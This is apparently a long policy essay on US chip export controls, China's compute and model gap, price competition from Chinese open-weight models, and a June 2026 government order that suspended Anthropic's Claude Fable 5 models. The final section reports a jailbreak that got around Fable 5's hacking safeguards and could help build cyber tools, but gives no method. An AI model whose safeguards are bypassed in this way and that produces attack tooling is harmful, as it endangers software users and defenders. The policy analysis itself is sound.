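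A contract manufacturer may still not know whom it is working for. Engineers who took apart Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, found processors made by TSMC and memory from the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Epoch AI. Since January 2025, a manufacturer must presume that an advanced chip from a designer the bureau has not approved is a restricted data-centre chip, unless it can show otherwise. The bureau corrected the chip definitions a month later in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), and in November 2026 it narrowed the ways to rebut the presumption.

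### Smuggling, subsidiaries and rented chips

The bureau relies on sellers to ask who their customers are and to stop a sale when something looks wrong. In 2023 it added five "red flags" to the list of warning signs that exporters must look for. Smugglers get around this by naming a false buyer or by moving the chips on after a lawful sale. Nobody has a reliable count of the chips that reach China this way. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling memory helps Huawei but does not make it competitive. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied to it, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

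Some of the leakage came from confusion about the law. When the government stopped enforcing the worldwide framework in May 2025, some sellers may have assumed that the 2023 rule on companies with Chinese parents had lapsed too. Quartz (2026) describes concern that Chinese AI companies used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are more powerful than any the January rule allows into China. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued guidance on the 2023 rule in 2026 to clear up the confusion.

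Renting computing power abroad was simpler and legal. The bureau decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer that could not import Nvidia chips could therefore use thousands of them in a data centre in another country. This became a major source of compute. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report that cites the South China Morning Post, puts China's remote access to foreign clouds at the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026 and gives a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

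The rule of 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from getting round the existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). It requires a licence for the hardware if the seller knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with parent companies in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. That is the capacity of about 760 H100s, so training a frontier model would trigger the requirement but small rentals would not. The rule still does not treat the rental itself as an export.

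Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule with several provisions against evasion. The rule counts linked data centres as one, so an operator cannot split a large customer among several sites. It also covers changes of use, so a buyer cannot purchase chips for permitted customers and later switch to Chinese customers. Finally, it requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk that buyers will pass them on.

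Chips already installed are harder to control because no new shipment gives the bureau a reason to step in. Data centres that were serving large Chinese customers before the rule have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for operators that want to buy the next generation of chips, but weaker for those that have all the chips they need. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", so operators may challenge them.

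Congress could settle the question by bringing remote access under export law. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would do this, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. Other pending bills address different gaps. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to carry a means of verifying their location, which would make smuggled chips easier to trace. The MATCH Act would press allied countries to adopt controls on chip-making equipment as strict as the American ones. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with arms sales.

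### The gap in computing power

Researchers compare chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same processing power. On this measure, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia to produce 23 million. Huawei's output would be just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and no more than 6 per cent at the extremes of the estimates. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and its average chip is between six and seven times as powerful.

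*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the computing power of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units in satellite photographs to estimate how much power the buildings could draw, then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips probably filled each building as it opened. Their estimate is about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or 81,000 H100-equivalents.

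The Horinger site in China has roughly 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. The 90 per cent confidence interval for Horinger's capacity is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so the share could be from about 3 to 12 per cent. By the same figures, Colossus 2 has more computing power than all the AI chips that Huawei will make in 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that Horinger will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

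These comparisons overstate the gap in computing power available to the two countries' developers. China has other large sites, and its companies also use imported, smuggled and rented chips. If the estimate for foreign clouds is right, Chinese companies can rent more computing power in 2026 than Huawei will produce that year. The November rule could therefore matter more than another change to the chip thresholds.

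Export controls explain only part of the gap, because Nvidia and TSMC were well ahead of their Chinese competitors before 2022. The controls stop Chinese companies from making up the difference by buying from Nvidia and TSMC, and they stop SMIC from buying the machines it would need to catch up. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

### The gap between models

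China trails the United States by much less in AI models than in chips. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, puts the American lead in models at three to six months and describes it stretching to nine as China loses access to American technology. Because the best Chinese models are mostly open-weight, this lead also roughly measures how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

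Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, helps developers with perhaps a twentieth of the domestic chip supply stay within months of the leaders. Parekh names three American sources that kept Chinese developers close: smuggled Nvidia chips, rented Nvidia chips and the outputs of American models. In November 2026 the American government and the leading laboratories moved against all three at once.

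Chinese developers seem to expect export controls to slow them down. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Business Times, November 2026) reported that Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas Nvidia chips. The article relies on unnamed sources, and Moonshot may find other chips or ways to use fewer.

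A longer gap between releases increases a company's average lag behind the frontier, even if each new model is no further behind when it comes out. Suppose a company releases a model that is four months behind the frontier and replaces it after six months. Just before the replacement, the company is ten months behind, and its average lag over the cycle is seven months. If the cycle lengthens to a year and everything else stays the same, the lag peaks at 16 months and averages ten. If Moonshot's expectation is right, its average lag would therefore grow by about three months, which is close to the change Parekh describes for China as a whole.

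### Whether the controls slow China or make it self-sufficient

Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, argued in April 2026 that chip controls push China to develop more efficient AI and its own chips. On this view, the United States gains a few years but loses leverage over a rival that would otherwise have kept buying American products. A member of Congress had already passed on a similar warning from a constituent about the first rule in 2022, that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones.

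Huawei's recent designs support part of this argument. Because high-bandwidth memory is scarce, Huawei built one version of its Ascend 950 with slower, more plentiful memory and intended it for the stage of answering a question where memory speed matters least. Huawei also compensates for weak chips by joining 384 of them into one system, where Nvidia joins 72. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that the memory bandwidth of Chinese chips grew by about 24 per cent a year from 2017 to 2025, faster than that of Western chips. Chinese developers are also trying to train models on domestic chips. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese accelerators, although Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether the claim is technically plausible.

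Supporters of export controls reasonably argue that efficiency does not remove the advantage of having more compute unless extra compute stops being useful. A method that gets more out of each chip also works for a company with 20 times as many chips, and Chinese developers publish many of their methods, so competitors can use them. Efficiency can still help a company with fewer chips stay competitive.

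Supporters of the controls have a weaker reply to the objection that controls push China toward self-sufficiency. They point out that China was already spending heavily on its own chip industry before 2022, so it would probably have tried to replace American chips anyway. But controls give Huawei customers who would have preferred Nvidia, and the money and experience it gains from them help it improve. American chip companies also lose revenue, though their position at home is a separate matter.

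The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that Huawei is too far behind for this to matter soon. According to the council, even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, which imply that a hundredfold increase would take Huawei to almost four times Nvidia's 2026 output. More usefully, the council estimates that 3 million H200s sent to China in 2026 would supply more computing power than China could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029.

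In practice, the January rule would not allow exports on that scale, because Nvidia would first have to ship 6 million H200s to American customers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million AI chips of all kinds worldwide in 2025. Selling China even 1 million H200s might slow Huawei's growth as a business, but it would give China more new computing power than Huawei's entire output for 2026.

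The case for export controls depends on when compute matters most. If the next three or four years are decisive, as Amodei believes, the case is strong, because China's shortages are severe now and Huawei's two main remedies will take years. Chinese production of high-bandwidth memory will not grow substantially until 2028, and Huawei does not expect to stack processor layers in its AI chips until 2030. If the competition lasts for decades, a self-sufficient Chinese chip industry could harm the United States more than the delay helped it. The evidence so far shows that the controls have greatly reduced China's supply of chips but have affected its models much less. The restrictions on rented chips are too recent to have changed either.

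### Whom the controls bind, and what they leave alone

These rules apply mainly to chip designers, manufacturers, equipment makers and data-centre operators. The rules are meant to weaken Chinese developers and the Chinese state. An American AI developer that sells no chips and rents no computing power to Chinese companies needs to do little to comply.

The controls block only one route to power, a rival country's purchase of compute. They do not limit how much compute an American developer may hold, and the November rule was written to avoid setting such a limit. It introduced licences for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries but exempted buyers headquartered in the United States, subject to reporting by the seller. As a result, a Malaysian company may need a licence for a data centre that an American company could build next door without one.

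The rules give officials considerable power over the companies that sell chips and computing power. Under case-by-case review, an exporter can meet every published condition and still be refused. Control over the policy has also shifted within the government. According to the bureau's own announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed its release. A chip company with billions of dollars in Chinese orders has a strong reason to stay on good terms with those officials. But their discretion over where chips go gives them no say in what an American developer does with chips at home.

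Colossus 2 is evidence of a large American lead over other countries, but it also puts a very large amount of computing power in the hands of one private company, SpaceX. The chip rules do not limit the size of Colossus 2, require SpaceX to share it or restrict how many people may direct its use.

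## What export controls do to the power of companies at home

Export controls can change the power of American companies indirectly, by affecting how strong their foreign competitors are, who can buy scarce chips and who may build data centres abroad. The evidence so far suggests that these side effects are modest and mostly favour frontier developers and large cloud companies at the expense of chipmakers.

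### Why a direct tool usually works better

Trade economists have studied a similar problem since the 1960s. In 1963 Jagdish Bhagwati and V. K. Ramaswami asked what a country should do about a domestic distortion, a flaw in its own markets such as monopoly or pollution. According to Econlib's *Jagdish Bhagwati*, their article introduced the targeting principle, that policy should correct a distortion directly and not through tariffs.

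Suppose steelmakers train workers whom other industries later hire, so the country would benefit from making more steel than the market provides. A production subsidy and a tariff on foreign steel would both raise output, but the tariff would create a new distortion by making every buyer of steel pay more. *The Generalized Theory of Distortions and Welfare* (Bhagwati 1969) ranks the policies for this kind of problem. A tax or subsidy on production is best, a tariff is among the second-best choices, and a tax or subsidy on consumption does not help.

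Bhagwati extends the principle to "non-economic" objectives, such as national defence. The most efficient policy is again the one that acts directly on what the government wants to change, so a trade measure is the best tool when the goal is to limit trade itself.

These papers are about tariffs and subsidies, so they apply to AI and political power only by analogy. By that analogy, an export control is a direct tool for keeping chips from China but an indirect one for restraining an American company. A reader of the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional made a related criticism of the January 2025 worldwide chip framework, citing Tinbergen's rule that each policy instrument should have one target. The reader argued that the United States was using export controls to pursue far too many goals.

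An indirect border measure can still be worth using if the government cannot use the direct tool and the measure does more good than harm. In *Free Trade Today* (2001), Bhagwati accepts that a very small tariff would generally improve matters in a distorted economy, though he considers the point unimportant. A tariff can also take some of a foreign monopolist's profit, as the textbook chapter *The Case of a Foreign Monopoly* explains, although a more direct policy would do better.

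A country can restrain a monopolist at home by letting in more foreign competition. Levinsohn (1991) tested this idea in *Testing the Imports-as-Market-Discipline Hypothesis* by measuring how far Turkish manufacturers' prices exceeded their costs as trade policy changed. The gap moved in the predicted direction in all five industries where the theory applied, and the change was statistically significant in four. An export control that weakens a foreign competitor tends to reduce this competition.

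### A worked example

Suppose American buyers' demand for an AI service is *P* = 100 − *Q*, where *P* is the price and *Q* is the quantity they buy. The leading American company supplies each unit at a cost of 20. A foreign company offers an equally good service at 35. If the leader charged more than 35, its customers would leave, so it charges 35, sells 65 units and makes a profit of (35 − 20) × 65 = 975.

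Now suppose export controls raise the foreign company's cost to 50. The leader can then raise its price to 50, and although it sells only 50 units, its profit rises to 1,500. If the foreign service disappears, the leader maximises its profit, (*P* − 20)(100 − *P*), by charging 60, and earns 1,600.

| Foreign substitute | Price | Units sold | Leader's profit | Buyers' gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
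| Available at 35 | 35 | 65 | 975 | 2,112.5 |
| Available at 50 | 50 | 50 | 1,500 | 1,250 |
| Not available | 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 800 |

The buyers' gain is the difference between the most they would have paid and what they do pay, which here equals *Q*² ÷ 2. When the substitute's cost rises from 35 to 50, the leader's profit rises by 525 and buyers lose 862.5. Removing the substitute adds only another 100 to the leader's profit. A control can therefore help a company at home without destroying a foreign competitor, and most of the benefit comes from the first increases in the competitor's cost.

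The last two rows resemble a standard comparison between tariffs and quotas. In Macmillan's *Conclusions*, part of a trade textbook, a home monopolist protected by a tariff still cannot use its market power, because buyers can import by paying the tariff. A quota limits how much they can import, so the monopolist can cut production and raise the price.

In this example, if a second American company could supply the service at 30, the price would fall to 30 and the leader's profit to 700, even with the export controls in place. A 35 per cent tax on profits would reduce the leader's profit from 1,500 back to 975, but buyers would still pay 50. The better domestic tool depends on whether the concern is the company's wealth or its hold on customers.

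The example treats the two services as identical, although buyers may trust one supplier more or find that its model works better. It also measures power only through prices and profits. A company could sell its services cheaply and still gain power by using unreleased models internally or building secret loyalties into its systems. Foreign competition would limit such a company's revenue but would not reveal either practice.

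### Chinese models as a check on American prices

In practice, Chinese open-weight models are the foreign substitute. ChinaTechNews' *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026) reports that in July 2026, about 750,000 words of output cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable, $15 from Moonshot's Kimi K3, $4.40 from Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and 87 cents from DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

List prices exaggerate some of these gaps because some models write much more than others to complete the same task. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares the cost of running one standard set of tests: $5,631 for Fable 5, $3,443 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, $2,437 for Kimi K3 and $712 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3's list price was 70 per cent below Fable 5's, but running the tests on it cost only 57 per cent less.

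American developers have already responded to Chinese competition. *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced price cuts of 80 and 20 per cent on two of its GPT-5.6 models, and that Anthropic dropped a planned price increase for Sonnet 5. Competition between the two companies and falling costs probably contributed too, so these decisions do not show how much of the pressure came from China.

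Large customers are also moving work to cheaper models. AT&T runs about 40 per cent of its AI workload on open models and plans to reach 70 per cent within a year, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Financial Times. Tinder's projected annual spending on AI rose from $1 million in January to $10 million in July, and the company now sends some user requests to open-weight models. Not all of these models are Chinese, but DeepSeek's share of AI use on Vercel, an American platform for building software, rose from under 1 per cent in April to 17 per cent in May, according to 智东西's *OpenAI、Anthropic急了？* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal.

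The foreign company in the worked example keeps the price at 35 without selling a unit. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same reasoning to open-weight models. A customer who could credibly switch to one can bargain for a lower price, so the model may restrain prices even with no market share. Patience (2026), in *Edition 15* of a newsletter on the AI business, likewise argues that open-weight models can set the price without winning market share.

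That check is weaker for the most valuable work. Liu reports that eight of the ten models that processed the most text on the routing service OpenRouter in August were Chinese, but that Chinese models led in spending in only seven of nearly 30 task categories. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on the same service, found that even very large price differences did not fully shift demand. Closed models kept their pricing power in tasks where failure would have serious consequences. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, down from 147 per cent in the previous quarter, according to Patience.

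Taboga attributes this to what American companies sell along with the model. Customers get a service that works with their other software, a contract they trust and enough computing power to answer their requests, and switching to another provider takes time and money. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, futures linked to OpenAI fell by 5.0 per cent and those linked to Anthropic by 1.8 per cent, while shares in the Chinese developer Zhipu fell by 35.1 per cent. Other news also moved markets on those days, and the futures trade thinly on cryptocurrency exchanges. Still, investors seem to have seen Kimi K3 as a greater threat to other Chinese developers than to the American leaders.

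### How the controls change that competition

Export controls do not make a published Chinese model more expensive to run in the United States. Once a Chinese developer such as Moonshot releases a model's weights, an American cloud company can run it on its own Nvidia chips, and competition between hosts keeps the price close to the cost of renting the chips. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that the controls limit what China can build in hardware but do not stop Chinese open-weight models from competing worldwide as software.

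The controls can, however, delay the next Chinese model. If a lack of overseas Nvidia chips slows Moonshot's releases as much as the company expects, American buyers will choose between an expensive current model and a free one that is further out of date. For demanding work, that is similar to raising the cost of the free model. A chip shortage also limits the services Chinese companies run themselves. Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers after launching Kimi K3 because it could not serve them all.

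The controls may also have strengthened the competition they were meant to hold back. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) argue that uncertain access to foreign technology gives Chinese developers more reason to share models they can run and adapt locally. They counted how often developers copied language-model projects on the code-sharing site GitHub to work on them. Around major American policy announcements, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States.

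This is a correlation, and the increase is only about one extra copy per project every seven weeks. China was already promoting open-source software before the chip controls, and a trailing company has commercial reasons to give its model away. The controls therefore probably did not create China's open-weight industry, though they may have encouraged it.

The chip controls have not yet given American developers much more power over prices, because competition from China grew stronger while the controls were in force. The newer restrictions on rented chips could change that.

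*Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests that a competitor like DeepSeek might have appeared in the United States if the country had supported a wider variety of AI companies. The targeting principle implies that more competition at home is a better answer to the power of American developers than reliance on Chinese companies, whose access to chips the US government is trying to cut.

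### Proposals to restrict Chinese models in the United States

An import restriction would affect this competition more directly than a chip control does. A ban on Chinese models would remove the foreign substitute, as in the last row of the table. Weaker measures, such as warnings and disclosure rules, would make the models less attractive.

In November 2026 the US government was considering a rule that would make companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. The rule would cover companies such as Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. Officials hoped to discourage the practice without a new restriction that would anger industry or Beijing, according to a Reuters report carried by ChinaTechNews, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

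Officials have also discussed issuing cybersecurity warnings, limiting government purchases and using the Entity List. According to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), a listing would effectively block Americans from accessing a developer's technology without a licence. That is doubtful for open-weight models, because the list mainly restricts what Americans may supply to a company. Zhipu is already on the list, and American companies still use its GLM models. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, as of October, the government had not listed any Chinese developer for distilling American models.

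The case for restrictions rests mainly on security. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months investigating the use of Chinese models. They obtained records from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which develops the coding tool Cursor. In their joint report, they warn that Zhipu's newest model can build complete cyberattack tools, and that anyone can remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They add that companies may not know which products contain Chinese models, because developers can adapt and rename them.

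The House investigation also gives reasons to doubt that Chinese competition will last. Chinese developers are running at a heavy loss with state support, some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models. American customers could therefore lose their cheap alternative even if Washington did nothing. Models they had already downloaded would keep working but would soon fall behind newer ones.

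An American substitute for Chinese open-weight models would remove most of the conflict between security and competition. The House investigation found that the United States lacks an open-weight model that can match the Chinese ones on price and performance, and its first group of recommendations calls for building one. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. In October Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which it calls the most capable American open-weight model so far.

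Some closed American models are also cheap. In Taboga's comparison, the tests cost $640 with xAI's Grok 4.5, slightly less than with GLM-5.2. A ban on Chinese models would therefore leave buyers with more than one supplier, unlike in the worked example. But they would depend on a few American companies, which could later raise their prices or stop publishing weights.

### Licences that favour large cloud companies

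A licensing system can also determine which American companies can grow abroad. The clearest case is the abandoned worldwide framework of January 2025, which divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could receive chips with few limits, while China and other embargoed countries were almost entirely shut out. Most countries were in a middle group, each with a cap equal to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips over three years.

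Large cloud companies could avoid the country caps. A company based in the United States or one of the 18 allies could apply to become a "universal verified end user". If it met strict rules on security and reporting, it could build data centres in the middle group without a licence for each shipment, and its chips did not count towards a country's cap. It had to keep at least three-quarters of its AI computing power in the United States and those allies, and could place no more than 7 per cent in any one country in the middle group. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States.

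Because these limits were percentages, a larger company received a larger allowance. A cloud company with the equivalent of 2 million H100s could have placed 140,000 in one country, almost three times the country's cap, while a company with 20,000 could have placed 1,400. A local company without verified status would have had to compete for a share of the cap, apply for a more limited status or keep its orders small.

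Critics saw this as a privilege for the companies that were already the largest. One reader of Hyperdimensional asked whether the framework was meant to "enshrine the hyperscalers [the largest cloud companies] as the gatekeepers of AI". The reader compared it to banking law, which makes banks check their customers on the government's behalf. Another participant agreed that it amounted to "pseudo nationalizing" the cloud companies. Verified status would have given the companies more power over foreign customers, but also made them depend on officials who could take it away.

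The framework would have strengthened companies such as Microsoft and Amazon against smaller and foreign cloud companies, but it would also have limited their expansion abroad. They could not have moved most of their computing power to wherever electricity was cheapest. Nobody can measure which effect would have been larger, because the framework never operated.

The rule of November 2026 contains a narrower version of the same preference, in its exemption for buyers with American headquarters.

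### Chips kept for American buyers

When chipmakers cannot meet demand, every chip that goes to China is one that an American buyer could have used. Export controls also hold prices down by keeping Chinese customers out of the market. A Hyperdimensional reader argued that without the controls, China would bid for as many chips as it could and push Nvidia's prices even higher. By this reasoning, the controls are partly a subsidy from chipmakers to chip buyers in the United States.

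Some members of Congress wanted to make this preference explicit. The GAIN AI Act of 2025 would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other restricted countries. The Senate included the proposal in its version of the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final law in December 2025. Nvidia opposed the proposal, while Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest buyers of its chips, supported it.

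A month later the Bureau of Industry and Security adopted a weaker form of the idea by tying a chipmaker's sales to China to its shipments at home. Shipments to any American company count, so the chipmaker can meet the condition with one order from a very large cloud company. The chipmaker must also promise not to delay American deliveries, but a small company would find this hard to enforce because it has little chance of proving that Chinese orders delayed its chips.

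A right of first refusal could help small buyers more, because a university or start-up with an unfilled order could in principle hold up an export. But the buyer would still have to pay the market price, and many small developers rent computing power from cloud companies instead of buying chips. Those developers would benefit only if the cloud companies passed on their savings.

Keeping chips at home favours American companies over Chinese ones but does not spread power among the American companies. It may concentrate power, since the companies with the most money can buy most of the additional supply. Corrigan identifies computing power as one of four points in the AI industry where large companies can hold back their competitors, and recommends more competition among the companies that provide it. An export rule could help increase that competition only if it also addressed which companies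 receive the chips.

### Lost sales for chipmakers

Chip companies bear the most obvious cost of the controls. When the government required licences for Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, Nvidia had stock it could not sell and recorded a loss of several billion dollars. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites an estimate that the restrictions would reduce Nvidia's sales by $8 billion in one quarter. Nvidia expected revenue of about $45 billion that quarter without those sales, so the controls cut its potential revenue by roughly 15 per cent.

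Chipmakers warn that export controls will reduce their revenue, leaving them less money for research, and that foreign customers will redesign their products to avoid American parts. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites research from the Center for Strategic and International Studies on both sides of this argument. One study warned of these effects, while another examined 30 companies and found no harm to innovation. Nvidia has also sold much of its supply to other customers.

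The loss of Chinese buyers is the one way the controls clearly reduce the power of some large American companies. Nvidia has great influence over AI because it decides which developers get the best chips and how soon. But the power Nvidia loses may pass to its largest customers. Without Chinese competition for chips, American cloud companies and developers have a better bargaining position, and they are at the centre of most concerns about AI-enabled power.

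The controls also affect companies that make chips for their own use less, because a company that runs its own chips in its own American data centres loses no sales to an export ban. Microsoft, for example, plans to introduce its Maia 300 chip in 2027, which Patience expects to make the company less dependent on Nvidia. Over time, the controls give companies that combine chips, data centres and models an advantage over those that only sell chips.

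### Data centres in allied democracies

Some people who worry about extreme concentration of power want more AI computing power outside the United States. 80,000 Hours lists data centres in other democracies among the policies that might help, because they would let more actors run advanced AI. Other countries could then run their own systems if an American company or the American government abused its position.

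The framework of January 2025 would have made this harder. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how several American allies were placed in its middle group and objected to the caps. A cap of about 50,000 H100s was less than two-thirds of the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger. An allied country could have exceeded its cap by inviting in a verified American cloud company, but that company would then have controlled the machines on the country's territory.

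A data centre's location is a poor guide to who controls it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) reviews 775 data centres outside the United States and concludes that American law may reach many of them through the companies that operate them. It suggests that this legal reach may be the US government's strongest means of influencing AI abroad after chip controls, and that American policymakers could encourage companies to keep operating data centres in important places. That would preserve American influence but do little to spread power beyond American companies.

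Most allied democracies face few chip restrictions now that the framework is gone. Brazil is an exception, because the November rule covers it. Elsewhere, money is the greater obstacle. *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (Aaronson, 2025) finds that export controls, subsidies and similar policies appear to help the countries that already have the largest technology companies, and that most governments cannot match what the leaders spend. An allied government can reduce its dependence by paying for data centres that a domestic company or public body operates, but it will still have to buy the chips from a few foreign suppliers.

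## Export-control law used against an American AI company

Chip controls affect most American AI developers only indirectly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export law directly to one of them, Anthropic. Within hours, customers everywhere, including in the United States, lost access to the company's two newest models.

Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and blocked many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations, which used it to defend software under a programme called Project Glasswing. Amazon researchers then found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

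The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter required the company to cut off access to two models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

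Besides asking its own users for passports, Anthropic would have needed its business customers to check their staff's nationality. Many companies build Claude into their own software, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that a foreign employee or contractor may use a model indirectly through such a system.

On 26 June a second letter let a group of American organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Fortune (2026) reported that this letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. The department withdrew all the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

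### How the order worked in law

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, as it had with Nvidia and AMD. Such a letter imposes a licence requirement immediately, without a draft rule or public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes the breadth of the June order as unprecedented. Letters to chip companies had concerned particular customers, while this one covered foreign nationals everywhere.

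The department cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown. A section of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The licence requirement applied to exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which change an item's user or use within the same foreign country. The deemed-export rule extended the requirement to foreign nationals inside the United States.

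Formally, American citizens could keep using both models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted to block Fable 5 for everyone and knew that Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing it. The government's account gives this some support. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and a withdrawal would have affected Americans too.

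### Whether access to a model is an export

The order depended on treating a person's use of a model as an export of that model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers three things the government might be trying to control: the model's weights, its outputs and access to it.

Model weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But Fable 5's weights never left Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would have affected some foreign employees but no ordinary users.

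The models' outputs are a possible target because the rules define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Instructions for building a cyberattack tool might qualify. However, the letter named the two models, not a type of output, and did not identify the controlled items that the models would help someone build.

Access is the hardest part to fit into the law. The Bureau of Industry and Security had never treated remote computing as an export, which is why Chinese companies could rent chips abroad. As Harvard Law Review points out, the bureau also explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology does not count as a "release" of it. A Fable 5 user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the weights or the code. The House of Representatives also voted for the Remote Access Security Act, which suggests that members thought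 the bureau lacked power over remote access.

The government could reply that access lets a foreign company distil the model, which transfers much of its ability without the weights. Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers can read, but excludes object code, which computers run, even though an engineer can sometimes recover source code from it. The comparison is reasonable, but a court might not find it decisive, because Chinese developers have already used distillation to stay close to American ones.

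The worldwide scope is another weakness. Mayer Brown accepts that the fear of foreign military intelligence using these models had a factual basis. But the regulation concerns particular countries, and the department used it to restrict Canadian office workers as well as Russian intelligence officers. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could instead publish a temporary control with technical thresholds, so that every developer would know which models the bureau was concerned about.

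Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. It argued that the government had exceeded its powers, and that a model and its outputs are "informational materials", which American sanctions law protects from restriction. The government withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may never decide whether they were lawful.

### The dispute over the jailbreak

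Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon work. He said that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the government used export controls as a last resort. Officials also feared that Chinese or Russian military intelligence services would use the models, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* (2026), which supports the order.

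Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws when Anthropic tested them on the same tasks. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5.

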